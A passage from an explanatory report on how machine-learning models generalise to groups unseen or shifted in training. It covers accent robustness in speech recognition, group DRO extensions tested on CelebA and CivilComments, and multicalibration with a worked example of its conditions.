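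A larger network did not close the gap between accents seen and unseen in training. From the smallest ordinary network to the largest, the error rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9% on seen accents and from 25.2% to 17.3% on unseen ones. The gap narrowed by about 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates grew from 1.9 to 2.5.

Lee and colleagues' method adds five small modules, called experts, at each of three points in the network. At first, training steers each accent towards its own expert. Later, training drops the accent labels, and the network learns to choose two experts for each recording. Each expert also produces a transcript, so the network can learn which experts transcribe a recording well. For a speaker with an unseen accent, the network then combines experts trained mainly on other accents.

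This is similar to assuming that a new group is a mixture of old ones, but it requires only that the skills needed for the old accents also help with the new one. Experts trained without accent labels or transcripts reduced the error rate on unseen accents to 15.4%. Adding accent labels lowered it to 14.2%, and adding transcripts lowered it to 12.5%. The gain was uneven, at 7.6 points for Hong Kong and 1.7 for India.

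A developer can also choose which speakers to record. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on small amounts of English, Spanish and Mandarin speech and tested it on accents it had not been trained on. In English, for example, the training speakers were American and the test speakers had six non-native accents. For the same total recording time, training on more speakers gave lower character error rates.

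| Language and total time | 5 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English, 300 minutes | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 300 minutes | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 150 minutes | 60.3% | 39.9% |

More training speech from one speaker did not substitute for speech from more speakers. As the amount from a single American rose to 40 hours, the error rate on American speech kept falling, but the rate on non-native accents stayed at about 20%.

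Adding accents to the training data hardly helped when the number of speakers stayed the same. But at most four of the 20 English speakers had another accent, with one speaker per accent, and all four were native English accents. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from many speakers with varied accents, especially accents closer to those in the test.

The experiment on held-out groups' survey answers is the closest comparison for countries, but it tested a different ability and gave the model sample answers from each new group.

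### When a known group changes

A group that is present in training can still be unfamiliar in use if the distribution within it changes, which breaks the second premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this on CelebA with a split in which blond men, the smallest group, appear only without glasses in training and only with glasses in the test.

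| Worst-group accuracy | Original data | Glasses only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| The paper's method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The 34.7-point fall for PDE mentioned at the start of the report comes from this CelebA test, not from Waterbirds. Group DRO's average accuracy barely moved, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because there are so few blond men. Their small number also makes the worst-group figures imprecise. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, the test set has about 170 of them, and only some wear glasses.

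The paper's method extends group DRO by also protecting against changes within each group. For each example, it finds the small change to the representation that raises the loss most, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\ell(z',y)\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Here z(x) is the representation of input x, and ε_g limits how far it may move. Small groups get a larger limit because a few examples represent a group less reliably. In CelebA, the limit for the 1,387 blond men is about seven times that for the largest group, which has 71,629 images. If the training data contains no men with glasses, moving the representation of a man without glasses might make it resemble that of a man with glasses, but reweighting the existing examples cannot produce one.

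A change of species was apparently much easier to handle than a change involving glasses. In the Waterbirds dataset, the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in the test. With corrected labels, this change lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 94.1% to 91.7% and the new method's from 95.1% to 93.7%.

Later work improved on these results by learning the limits from validation data. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* repeats the CelebA experiment and adds one on CivilComments. No toxic comment in the CivilComments training data mentioned both Black and white people, but every toxic comment in the test data that mentioned Black people also mentioned white people.

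| Worst-group accuracy after the change | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Earlier method with one tuned limit | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| New training, no movement of representations | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| New training, one learned limit | 81.8% | 59.5% |
| New training, a learned limit for each group | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Much of the improvement came without moving the representations. The new training adjusts most of the network to reduce the worst group's loss on the validation set, whereas group DRO uses that set only to choose settings. The comparison is therefore not entirely even, because the new training has more data to learn from. Average accuracy on CivilComments also fell, from 87.8% with group DRO to about 78.5% with learned limits.

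### Multicalibration

Calibration offers a different route to new populations. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which requires a model's risk scores to be right on average in each of a very large number of overlapping groups. Let p(x) be the score for a person with features x, rounded to a fixed set of values, and let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. For every group c on a list C and every score v, the condition is

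$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(y-p(x))\big]\Big|\le\alpha,$$

where the indicator **1** selects people with score v, and α is a small tolerance. The list can contain thousands of groups, such as "women over 60 with high blood pressure". A program must be able to work out membership from the features, so nobody has to record it separately.

Training repeatedly finds a group and score that violate the condition and corrects the score for that group. For example, if 40% of women over 60 with a score of 0.3 are ill, it raises their scores to 0.4. If the people affected make up a share m of the training population and their scores are wrong by r on average, the correction lowers the average squared error over that whole population by mr². A violation means that m|r| exceeds α, so each reduction is more than α², and the process must end within 1/α² corrections. Because every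 correction lowers the average error, this process avoids the trade-off between group and average error found in worst-group training.

In 2022 Kim, Kern, Goldwasser, Kreuter and Reingold showed that such a model can remain correct on average in populations that its developer never considered. They called this universal adaptability. Let w(x) be how much more common people with features x are in the new population than in the old one. If people with the same features face the same risk in both, then

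$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y-p(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side concerns only the training population. If w(x) is a weighted sum of groups on the list, multicalibration keeps it small.

For example, suppose 90% of the training population is type A, with a 10% risk of illness, and 10% is type B, with a 30% risk. A model that gives everyone a score of 12% is calibrated overall. A new population, from a country with no patients in the training data, is 40% type A and 60% type B. Its true average risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, so the model underestimates the average risk by 10 points. A model calibrated for both types gives scores of 10% and 30%, which average 22% in the new population.

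The guarantee has four conditions, and the example shows how each can fail:

- **Equal risk for equal features.** If type B people in the new country have a 45% risk, the true average is 31%, but the model still predicts 22%. No analysis of the training data could reveal this.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of person in the new population must occur in the old one. For a type C with no training examples, w(x) would be infinite.
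- **A rich enough list.** The groups on the list must be able to describe how the populations differ. A list of age bands is no help if the difference is in diet.
- **Moderate weights.** Here w(x) is about 0.44 for type A and 6 for type B. If each type contributes an error of up to 1 point to the training population's average, the new population's average can be wrong by up to 6.4 points.

The guarantee also concerns averages, not individual accuracy. A model that gives every type B person a score of 30% may be perfectly calibrated but still not show which of them are ill.

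These conditions are more plausible for hospital records than for images. People from a new country may have the same combinations of age, blood pressure and test results as people in the training data. Photographs of very dark skin may have no counterpart in a collection of photographs of light skin, in which case the overlap condition fails and the guarantee does not apply. A hospital can check overlap using the new patients' records alone, but it has to find out which of those patients became ill to check whether equal features mean equal risk.
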